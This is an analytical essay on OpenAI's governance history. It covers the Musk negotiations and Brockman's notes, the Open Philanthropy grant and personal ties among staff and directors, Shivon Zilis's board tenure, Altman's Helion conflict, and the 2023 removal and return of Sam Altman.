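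Over the winter the other founders considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens. OpenAI says Musk agreed to this in mid-January 2018. Some of OpenAI's safety staff objected, and on 31 January Musk wrote that he would not support the sale and that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He saw only two ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, or possibly both. The next day he forwarded an email from Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla. Karpathy argued that a for-profit OpenAI would attract a lot of investment but building a product would distract its researchers, and he saw no source of money on Google's scale except Tesla.

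Musk told the staff on 20 February that he was leaving. His stated reason was a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was developing its own AI (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). OpenAI says he supported its plan to raise billions but didn't believe it could succeed. On 25 March, Zilis told him that he was still technically a director and needed to send a one-line resignation.

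In the same email she told him that Altman was designing an investment for four or five large companies, with returns capped at 50 times what they put in. This plan grew into the capped-profit subsidiary of March 2019, which capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement. Musk asked him to say explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in the new company, and OpenAI says that Musk declined several offers of equity in it.

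### Brockman's notes, read twice

Musk's case that the others deceived him relied heavily on what Brockman wrote on 6 November 2017. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's conclusion, after breakfast with Sutskever, that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. They also quoted Brockman's remark that he and his colleagues "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they became a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie", his prediction that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him", and his view that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

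On this reading, Brockman and Sutskever had chosen a for-profit without Musk and knew that any assurance to him would be false. Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman wrote the entry after a meeting at which he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, which makes it look worse. Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive, according to the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026). This was a reason to hold a trial, not a finding of deceit. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, went further, saying there was substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

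OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer extracts, which change the meaning of several lines. Straight after the remark about a lie, Brockman drafted what they should tell Musk instead: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". He was giving himself a reason not to make the promise. The line about Musk's story follows a prediction that they could not turn OpenAI into a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", so it describes what would happen if they did. The words "morally bankrupt" come after a conversation in which Musk had encouraged them to try raising the money themselves, and the phrase reads as a limit Brockman was setting on his own conduct.

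The founders had not settled on a plan either. According to the longer notes, Sutskever had only "some pref for b-corp" and could "be made happy in the non-profit world". Altman preferred to keep Musk involved rather than "go to war". Brockman's first choice was a for-profit with suitable controls, his second was a well-funded nonprofit, and his third was to quit and start something else.

The longer text is strong evidence against the charge that the November notes record a settled plan to lie, but it doesn't clear Brockman of everything. OpenAI maintains that he and Sutskever did not hide their preference for a for-profit from Musk, which is hard to reconcile with Brockman's worry that they would not have been honest about "still wanting to do the for profit". On 31 January 2018, less than three months after writing "we truly want the b-corp", Brockman told Musk in an email that to keep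 the moral high ground they must "try our best to remain a non-profit". He also said that people had a "very large appetite" for investing and that Altman was working on a new way to raise money. Musk could have read the email, which OpenAI published in 2024, as a commitment to try to remain a non-profit or as a sign that OpenAI was considering outside investment.

The most revealing evidence of personal motive comes from notes that OpenAI itself published. "The true answer is that we want him out," Brockman wrote. He also looked forward to showing Musk that they could "outperform him even at something he's great at", which was fundraising. These lines, written that day, show relationship conflict and some rivalry. But the same notes record Sutskever's feeling that they "morally should not be kicking elon out" and should try to persuade him to stay. They had considered removing Musk from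 the board but didn't, and OpenAI says they thought keeping him was the moral thing to do. If so, a sense of obligation to Musk kept OpenAI a nonprofit for some months longer, while resentment of him worked against this.

OpenAI selected these extracts and left a marked gap in one. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI's rebuttal does not address the entry in which Brockman wrote of getting "out from Elon" and asked what would take him to $1 billion. Musk's lawyers also trimmed their quotations. They quoted him as wanting an "essentially philanthropic endeavor", but Brockman's notes of that September call show Musk asking how to "transition from non-profit" to such an endeavor in the form of a company.

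The meaning of the $1 billion entry depends on when Brockman wrote it. If Musk's offer was still open, Brockman was weighing a deal, as anyone would. If he had already assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, the entry suggests that the assurance was insincere. Local News Matters dates the entry to August 2017 and Fortune to September. Atkins (2026), in *What Will Take Me To $1B?*, puts it days after the assurance, and the emails show Brockman, Sutskever and Altman giving such assurances on 21 and 22 September. September is the most likely month. Brockman also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", which fits the days before 20 September, when an ownership offer was still open. But Musk set further terms in October, so the wording doesn't establish the exact date.

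### What would have happened without the quarrel?

Even without the quarrel, OpenAI would have needed far more money than donors were giving. Brockman and Sutskever hoped for hundreds of millions in donations, but Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. A donor whom Zilis's email calls Holden, apparently the OpenAI director Holden Karnofsky, disliked the for-profit plan and might have given more to a nonprofit. Altman suggested a figure of $100 million, but there was no firm commitment. Even $100 million would not have covered Brockman's upper estimate of costs for 2018. The cost of computing is therefore enough to explain why OpenAI took investors. Without the quarrel, it would probably have taken them in late 2017 instead of March 2019.

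The prospect of personal wealth helps explain why Brockman preferred a for-profit, in which he could own shares. In his deposition he agreed that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive that "definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026). He told the jury that $1 billion would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that his stake is now worth almost $30 billion. But money is a weaker explanation for refusing Musk. Without dilution by later investors, an 11 per cent stake would have been worth $1 billion once the company reached about $9 billion. If Brockman had held a tenth of Musk's share, the company would have had to reach $17–20 billion, so he had some reason to worry about the economics. Yet he and Sutskever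 told Musk that the prospect of money had made them too willing to give him control, so greed could have led them either to accept his terms or to refuse them.

The founders would probably have refused permanent control to a friend too. The objection to one person controlling AGI was in writing by 28 August, before the break with Musk. Brockman and Sutskever questioned Altman's motives as well as Musk's. When they accepted Altman as chief executive of the new company in 2019, he held no equity and answered to a nonprofit board that could dismiss him. Altman testified that when the founders asked Musk about succession, Musk said that maybe he should pass control to his children, which would have been alarming from anybody. However, Altman had an interest in Musk being refused control, because he wanted to be chief executive himself.

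Brockman and Sutskever's refusal to give Musk permanent control did not have to end the negotiation. Musk had said his control would be temporary, and they wanted a guarantee that it would end after two or three years. A binding date would have largely satisfied both sides, and people who trusted each other might well have agreed on one. Musk broke off the talks nine minutes after receiving their email, without answering its point about control. He had a sensible reason to stop donating, since he didn't want to fund a start-up that others might take for themselves, but that reason didn't apply to a company in which he would have held the majority. His withdrawal is the most plausible case in these months of personal conflict distorting a decision. The counterargument is that both sides learned something true from the quarrel. If Musk reacted this way to a polite objection, the others had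 learned something about how he would use control, and acting on that knowledge isn't distortion.

If the founders and Musk had resolved their differences, Musk would have owned most of OpenAI and run it for at least a few years. Joining Tesla was less likely on any terms, because the objections concerned shareholders, strategy and where the staff wanted to work, and would have applied even if Tesla's owner had been well liked.

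The partnership with Microsoft would have been harder under Musk. When Microsoft offered cheap computing in 2016 in return for help with promotion, he wrote that the terms made him feel "nauseous", and he agreed only after Microsoft dropped that condition. He did not object in December 2018 when Altman told him of a plan to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, but by then OpenAI was no longer his company to protect. He seems unlikely to have made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, as the others did in 2019. Google, whose co-founder Larry Page had once been his friend, was the rival he most wanted to beat, so a Musk-led OpenAI would probably have relied on Tesla for money and computing while remaining a separate company.

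Under Musk's plan, the nonprofit might also have lost control of OpenAI. Directors appointed by him and the other founders would have governed the new company, and on the September call he said only that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form". After he left, the others put the for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's board. They gave the mission as their reason. Another may have been Brockman's belief that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

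## Did family and romantic ties sway OpenAI's donors and directors?

The head of one of OpenAI's largest donors had recently joined its board when the founders began arguing in 2017 over who would control a for-profit company. He shared a house with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them. A director who joined the board in 2020 worked for Musk and later had children with him. These ties are undisputed, but it is much less clear whether a donor or director without them would have acted differently.

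### The $30 million grant

Holden Karnofsky founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Moskovitz's wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky, its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy would receive no shares. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the public page that gives these terms, also discloses that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

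Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly to gain influence. It wanted to be close to an industry organisation that was trying to build world-changing AI, was advancing the field and employed top researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It believed that safety research would gain standing if people inside such an organisation did it, and that a director could press for more of it. Open Philanthropy wrote that general support would probably do some good by itself, but that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their designers intend), study of future policy problems and good basic research.

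OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support and a board seat. Open Philanthropy's staff then visited OpenAI's office and talked to OpenAI's leaders, other AI labs and safety groups, and their own technical advisors. Open Philanthropy did not name the employee who investigated the grant. It also did not mention any recusal, so it is unknown whether Karnofsky, Amodei or Christiano stayed out of any part of the decision.

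Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and at least two of those advisors worked for OpenAI. It is not known whether they gave an opinion on their own employer. If they did, their jobs gave them a conflict of interest, whether or not they knew Karnofsky outside work. Living with him could have made it worse, because people tend to question a housemate's enthusiasm less than a stranger's. Open Philanthropy treated the friendships as an advantage, writing that existing "informal relationships" between the two staffs would help them communicate.

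### Was the grant too large?

The blogger Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he called it the largest grant Open Philanthropy had ever made. He recalled other commenters complaining that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group devoted to AI risk, had received a sixtieth as much, which would be $500,000.

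Open Philanthropy expected its funding of OpenAI to surprise readers. It wrote that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult", but it gave several reasons. It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have much more influence on events than groups that only studied the risks. OpenAI also had other donors, so it would not become dependent on one funder.

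Hoffman objected to the endorsement he thought OpenAI was getting, not to the engagement or the shared house. Some people had called the board seat cheap because $30 million was only 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI had announced at its launch. Hoffman replied that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, it must be getting something else. He thought future donors would see a respected safety funder backing OpenAI and conclude that OpenAI was good for safety. A commenter who was friends with the person she called the strongest link between the two organisations answered that OpenAI hardly needed the endorsement, since it already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Another commenter pointed out that the $1 billion was only pledged and that $30 million might be a large part of the cash available.

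The donation figures support the point about cash. If Open Philanthropy paid all of the grant, the money made up more than a fifth of OpenAI's donations from 2016 to 2020, which undermines Hoffman's premise that the payment was nominal. But Hoffman had already argued that if the money did matter, Open Philanthropy was expanding an organisation that he believed made AI more dangerous.

Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked about harmful side effects. He accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, but thought OpenAI was probably more concerned about the risks than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He also said that judging the grant was different from judging OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. Neither man mentioned the family ties in that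 exchange.

Dustin Moskovitz made a different argument in an online discussion of the grant. After rereading messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that OpenAI would certainly have started without it. He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company earlier, or its first donors would have given more. Moskovitz isn't neutral, because he co-founded the organisation that made the grant, but his view fits what the founders' emails show about the rising cost of computing. His argument concerns the grant's effect on OpenAI, so it doesn't help establish whether personal ties affected Open Philanthropy's decision to make the grant.

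### What might Open Philanthropy have done without the ties?

The funder's choice of OpenAI probably didn't depend on family or romantic ties. DeepMind belonged to Google, so it couldn't offer an outside charity a seat on the board of an independent lab. OpenAI was therefore the only realistic option for a funder that wanted a say inside a leading AI organisation. The funder also correctly predicted that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important, which makes it harder to attribute its judgement to affection.

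The form and size of the grant are more open to doubt. A funder with no friends at OpenAI might have paid for the safety research that OpenAI asked about and waited a year or two before offering general support. Open Philanthropy was confident enough to give general support without waiting. It had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI widely, but it no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI's leaders and described them as "highly value-aligned with us".

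Some of this confidence presumably came from what Karnofsky's housemates told him. That would be distortion only if he gave their opinions more weight because of his personal ties to them rather than their knowledge. The evidence doesn't show which he did, but an account of the internal discussion might, particularly if someone had argued for a smaller grant and lost.

Gompers and colleagues traced most of the harm from investors' personal ties to the period after the investment, which gives more reason to worry about what happened after the grant. Karnofsky's job on the board was to oversee safety at a lab that employed his housemates and, later, Daniela Amodei. The little that is known of his conduct doesn't suggest he was reluctant to object. If he was the "Holden" in Zilis's 2017 email, he disliked the founders' plan for a for-profit. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's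 leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but added that it is "pretty tough" to establish what difference any one director makes.

### From public to private disclosure

Five months after the grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing disclosures of personal ties and removed most of its old ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some had unnecessarily infringed the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few, including the one about Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano, either because people had already discussed them in public or because readers needed them to understand the basic case for a grant.

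Open Philanthropy employees who investigate grants must still tell the people who approve those grants about any relevant ties. A later conflict of interest policy also requires these employees to list relatives, romantic partners, close friends and financial interests that might overlap with their work, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team can then tell them to inform the approvers, withdraw from the investigation or have an independent reviewer assess the grant. Open Philanthropy described fewer precautions in 2017. It has never banned grants where a personal tie exists, because it believes a ban would rule out some of its best opportunities.

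The newer system probably prevents distortion better but makes it harder for outsiders to detect. In 2017 a sceptical reader could learn about the engagement and give less weight to Open Philanthropy's reasoning. If a similar grant went through today, that reader might never hear of the relationship.

### Karnofsky at Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Dario is its chief executive and Daniela is its president. Karnofsky, by then Daniela's husband, left OpenAI's board in 2021 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the appointment but confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman (2025) for *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI safety strategy*. He works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models, and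 reports to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer.

His record is enough to explain why he got the job, without favouritism. He had led one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, he had written about voluntary commitments such as this policy while a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Many companies would have wanted to hire him for the same work.

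The policy is a greater concern than the appointment, because Karnofsky may have to recommend a delay that would cost his wife's company a great deal of money. Reporting to Kaplan puts only a little distance between him and his relatives, since Karnofsky's brother-in-law runs the company where Kaplan works. Mathews and Goldman don't report any decision that the tie changed. To find one, an outsider would need to see what Karnofsky recommended in private and what Anthropic then did.

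### Zilis and Musk

Shivon Zilis was already a venture capitalist specialising in AI when she met Musk through OpenAI. Brockman offered her the post of chief operating officer in its early days, but she chose to advise OpenAI unpaid for ten hours a week instead. She later took senior jobs at Musk's companies, including Tesla and Neuralink. During the 2017 negotiations she was the go-between for the founders. She testified that they were "kind of bad at speaking together sometimes" (quoted in Hinchliffe, 2026, *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*).

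In 2018, after Musk left the board, Zilis texted him to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI to "keep info flowing" or begin to distance herself. She wanted guidance on "how to do right by you". Musk told her to stay close and friendly, and said he would try to recruit several OpenAI employees to Tesla, according to Gold's *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness*. That spring, she told him about Altman's plan for an investment with capped returns.

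This exchange is strong evidence of where her loyalty lay in 2018, because it was private and written at the time, and she had no reason to exaggerate. But she was not yet a director, and she and Musk had no children together. Her loyalty then came from a job and a friendship. The other founders also knew she worked for him, even if they didn't know about this exchange.

Altman later invited her to join the board, and she joined in 2020. She gave birth to twins the following year. She had signed a confidentiality agreement with Musk and, according to MyJoyOnline, gave that as her reason for not telling Altman who their father was. She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, after a news outlet informed her that it was about to publish the story. OpenAI's board had therefore worked for at least six months without knowing that one of its directors had a family tie to a former co-chair.

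### Why did the board keep her?

The board discussed whether Zilis could remain and decided she could. Brockman testified that she had described her relationship with Musk as platonic. Zilis testified that Musk had at first been a donor rather than a partner, although they had been romantically involved years earlier. Brockman also said he "really trusted her to keep the Elon and OpenAI parts separate", according to Sarkari Forms.

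The directors might not have kept someone they liked less. Altman and Brockman were her friends, and both wanted her to stay. She had concealed an important fact and told them only when they were about to read it in the news. A board of strangers might well have asked her to resign over the concealment alone, without deciding whether she had done anything improper.

The board also had practical reasons to keep her. It had known from the start that she worked for Musk, so it had already accepted a conflict of interest, and in 2022 he had not yet launched a competing AI company. Brockman testified, "We trusted her to keep the Elon conflict under control." This suggests that the board valued her partly because she was close to Musk, so learning that she was closer than it had thought might not have seemed a reason to remove her. Friendship probably made the decision easier, but the directors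 had enough other reasons that they could have reached it without friendship. All of this rests on testimony given almost four years later by people on, or close to, opposite sides of a lawsuit. Zilis was originally a plaintiff alongside Musk and withdrew before the trial.

### What did she do as a director?

Zilis denied that the tie affected her work. When a lawyer asked whether her loyalties were divided, she said she had "an allegiance to the best outcome" of AI for humanity. She also testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk once she was on the board.

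OpenAI's lawyers presented messages that appeared to show Zilis keeping Musk informed of OpenAI's decisions after he left, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). OpenAI had a tactical reason to argue that she had kept him informed, because the more Musk knew about its plans, the weaker his claim that its founders had deceived him, and the easier it was to show that he had sued too late. The messages from 2018 show that she gave Musk information before she became a director, but not that she passed on confidential board information between 2020 and 2023. The jury did not have to decide whether she had.

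Zilis's 2023 vote to approve a contract with Microsoft is the best evidence in her favour. Under the contract, Microsoft invested $10 billion and gained greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. Musk later made it central to his lawsuit, calling it the point at which the other founders "stole the charity". If Zilis had been on the board to protect Musk's interests, she would probably have opposed the contract, or at least abstained.

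The vote shows independence only if she knew or suspected at the time that Musk would object, and his public criticism appears to have come afterwards. If they really did not discuss OpenAI, as she testified, she may not have known his opinion. Her vote would then be consistent with her account of keeping the two parts of her life separate, but it would not show that she chose OpenAI over him.

She later came closer to Musk's position. Gold reports that her view of OpenAI changed after Musk criticised the investment and after Microsoft's Nadella helped to restore Altman in November 2023. She said the protections they had built into the nonprofit seemed to have been "ripped out or lost its teeth". Musk may have influenced her, but Altman's return was also new information, and people with no connection to Musk drew similar conclusions from it. She had already left the board by then, so her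 change of mind can't have affected her votes as a director.

Zilis also considered Altman a friend, and he had invited her onto the board. That friendship could have affected the same vote in the opposite direction. Hwang and Kim linked social ties of this kind to weaker supervision. Her relationship with Musk attracted far more attention, but her friendship with Altman was at least as relevant to a vote on a deal he wanted. She had begun to doubt his candour while she was a director, though.

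### Her resignation

Zilis left in March 2023. Peterson reported at the time, in *Shivon Zilis, Musk Associate, Leaves OpenAI Board*, that her departure followed Musk's public criticism of OpenAI. Zilis gave a more specific reason in messages to a friend, saying she had to resign because Musk's "effort has become well known", meaning the AI company he was starting. "When the father of your babies starts a competitive effort" and will recruit from OpenAI, she wrote, "there is nothing to be done". She was "bummed" about leaving.

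Her resignation is the one decision in the story that her connection to Musk clearly changed, because she wanted to stay. It was also the right decision, and the one that conflict-of-interest rules are meant to produce. Even without the children, she could hardly have stayed on OpenAI's board while she was a senior executive at a company owned by Musk, who was now building a direct competitor to OpenAI.

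The timing of Zilis's resignation is more troubling, because OpenAI alleged that she knew of Musk's plan before the public did. Her words to her friend fit that allegation, since she linked her resignation to the plan becoming well known, not to learning of it. If she stayed for weeks after she knew, she was receiving confidential information about OpenAI while its future competitor was preparing to recruit its staff. A director with no tie to Musk who heard of the plan would have had good reason to warn the board. If Zilis said nothing, her silence is the most plausible case of her tie to Musk distorting her conduct as a director. The date on which Musk told her, along with anything she told Altman or Brockman in the following days, would settle the question.

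### The comparison with Helion

OpenAI's board faced a more conventional conflict of interest over Helion Energy, a start-up trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman became Helion's chairman in 2015 and invested $375 million of his own money in 2021. While Zilis was a director, the board considered a large agreement to buy energy from Helion, which had not shown that it could produce power at scale. Zilis testified that Altman and Brockman had a financial interest in the company, that the board knew this, and that neither voted on the deal, according to Local News Matters.

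Zilis was still uneasy even though they had followed the usual procedure. She called the proposal "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology", unlike the other deals the board had considered. She knew from Altman's stake why he might favour Helion, but not whether anyone would have brought the deal to the board if he had owned no part of the company.

Altman's account of his recusal leaves that possibility open. He told the jury that he consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Musk's lawyer asked what this meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire. A chief executive who stays out of those two stages could still suggest the supplier or set priorities that make a deal with it attractive. Altman acknowledged that securing energy and computing power takes up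 "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI, and he did that work while he chaired Helion's board.

The House Oversight Committee (2026) raised a more serious allegation in a letter to Altman on 8 May. It quoted reporting by *The Wall Street Journal* that Altman had proposed an OpenAI investment of about $500 million in Helion, at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times the company's previous value. Some employees reportedly avoided an internal chat channel about the investment because they feared their comments might end up in court. The committee asked for documents and a briefing but made no finding in the letter.

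The proposal caused concern because Altman stood to gain much more on paper than OpenAI would have invested. He owned about a third of Helion, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025. A $500 million investment by OpenAI at a $35 billion valuation would have raised the value of his stake to more than $11 billion, a gain of about $10 billion. He could have turned that gain into cash only if other buyers accepted the price.

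Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 as OpenAI and Helion began to explore working together. Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026) reported that he kept his financial interest and said he would take no part in negotiations. A Helion spokesperson also said he had recused himself from a potential deal. OpenAI has never bought power from Helion, though a 2024 agreement gave it the opportunity to do so later. Axios' *OpenAI in talks with local fusion startup Helion* (2024) noted that Altman had reportedly stayed out of that year's talks.

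OpenAI might have agreed to buy power from Helion even if Altman had owned no stake in it. Microsoft, another large technology company, has agreed to buy electricity from Helion's first commercial plant from 2028, though Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI. But a buyer of future electricity risks less than an investor who pays for shares now, so Microsoft's contract is weak evidence for investing in Helion at more than six times its previous value. Altman's stake remains the more obvious explanation for why OpenAI would have considered that investment.

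The board could isolate the Helion conflict because directors knew which company was involved and which votes Altman and Brockman should miss. Zilis, by contrast, would have had to leave the room whenever the board discussed funding, recruitment, competitors or Musk himself, which would have excluded her from most of its work. Karnofsky could have stayed out of Open Philanthropy's decision on the grant, but the grant's main purpose was to put him on OpenAI's board.

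Recusal by the two Helion shareholders did not make the remaining directors impartial, because they still had to judge a deal that would benefit Altman, the chief executive they worked with. Brockman, OpenAI's president, also shares financial interests with Altman beyond Helion. The House committee noted that he holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. These holdings give him a financial reason to want Altman's other investments to succeed.

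## Why did OpenAI's board remove Sam Altman in 2023, and why did he return?

On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), they told Altman on a video call the next day, removed Greg Brockman from the board and announced that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had lost their seats.

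The directors gave almost no details at the time and explained themselves most fully later, under oath. Sutskever gave a deposition (testimony recorded before trial) in Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025, and in May 2026 the jury heard from him, Toner, McCauley, Mira Murati and Altman. They were recalling events from about two or more years earlier, and several had reputations or money at stake. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

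### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In 2023 he described his concerns to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, who asked for supporting screenshots. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. He responded with a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He believed the board should dismiss Altman.

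Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions with the directors, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a critical memo about Brockman, which Musk's lawyers still didn't have when they questioned Sutskever.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, then the chief technology officer. She had already complained to Altman. In a document from September 2022, which she apparently shared with him, she wrote that constant panic over projects and people "generates chaos and churn". She also asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she didn't hear them from others.

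Sutskever checked very little of what Murati told him. The memo included a claim about how Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he once ran. Murati had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap. He also repeated her claim about Brockman's previous job without asking Brockman. He accused Altman of misreporting the opinion of a colleague, Jason Kwon, on whether a new model needed a safety review, but didn't speak to Kwon. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." In the memo he had suggested that the directors talk to several other employees, but he didn't know whether they had.

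By 2025 Sutskever saw his reliance on second-hand accounts as a weakness. He said he had thought he knew what happened with the new model, GPT-4 Turbo, but realised in hindsight that he had only second-hand knowledge. He now considered such knowledge "an invitation for further investigation", but he had not learned anything that changed his view of the episode.

Murati's testimony later supplied some of the first-hand evidence that the memo lacked. She said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go to the deployment safety board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had created to review potentially risky models before release (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She also described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In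 OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Although Murati was the directors' main source of evidence and agreed with much of their complaint, she testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive.

### Waiting for a different board

Sutskever had held off on proposing the removal because he thought it would fail. He testified that he was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". In early 2023 the board had nine members. Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis left that March, and Will Hurd left a few months later to run for president. That left six directors. Altman and Brockman were certain to object, so the other four could dismiss Altman only if they all agreed.

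If Sutskever judged the earlier board correctly, Altman's friendships with directors had protected him for months. Hwang and Kim's findings about directors with social ties to the chief executive make this plausible. But "friendly" may just mean that the directors thought Altman was doing well. Zilis considered him a friend, but she raised concerns inside OpenAI after it released ChatGPT without telling the board. Sutskever never asked the larger board to remove Altman, so nobody knows how she or Hoffman would have voted.

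The board's empty seats were a source of conflict. *22nd November 2023* (Willison, 2023) discusses a press report that the board had been feuding for over a year, partly over whom to appoint. Toner testified that Altman stalled on adding a specialist in AI safety and contributed significantly to a deadlock. According to *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), which quotes her deposition, he generally proposed people with a commercial start-up background instead.

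Altman may have had a reason other than avoiding oversight to resist adding safety specialists to the board. Two of the four OpenAI considered, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, had ties to Open Philanthropy, where Toner had also worked, so adding them would have strengthened one professional circle on a small board. But Altman also proposed people close to him, including Bret Taylor, a technology executive. McCauley recalled, hesitantly, that Taylor had told D'Angelo he had known Altman for a very long time and had many connections to him. Both sides were apparently drawn to candidates from their own circles.

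### The case about oversight

Toner said the directors dismissed Altman for "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported. The pattern concerned his honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley's deposition is more specific. A lawyer put six incidents to her, and she agreed that each had contributed:

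- The board failed to add a safety expert and other independent directors, and Altman dragged his feet.
- Altman said the safety board had approved all three enhancements to GPT-4. The lawyer's question did not spell out what was wrong with this.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without the safety board's review.
- He did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT.
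- He misreported McCauley as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He said the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review.

The lawyer worded the descriptions and McCauley mostly answered "yes", so the list is better evidence of what worried her than of exactly what Altman said each time. Other witnesses support parts of it. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Zilis, who was still on the board then, testified that all the directors were extremely concerned.

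The directors also discovered that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up fund, which invested in young companies and gave them engineering help. D'Angelo began asking questions after other founders and investors raised the fund with him at a dinner. Toner thought Altman should have disclosed that he owned it, because he was on the board as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. According to *An OA update*, a comment on an internet forum, Altman explained that he had owned the fund himself to save paperwork and had then forgotten to transfer it to OpenAI.

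Altman rejected the general accusation in court, saying "I was not trying to deceive the board" and attributing the dispute to "misunderstandings". *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he was unaware of some of the specific accusations.

The directors could object to all six incidents without believing that a product was dangerous. They couldn't inspect the models or attend safety reviews, so they depended on Altman's account of what had happened. If he told them that a review was unnecessary when it wasn't, they couldn't do their job, even if the model turned out to be harmless. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, gave the jury the same opinion, but Musk's lawyers had hired him at $1,500 an hour and he was assuming that their version of the facts was true, Local News Matters reported.

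### Four directors with grievances

All four directors who dismissed Altman also had personal reasons to resent him. In most cases, the resentment came from the same events they cited as evidence against him.

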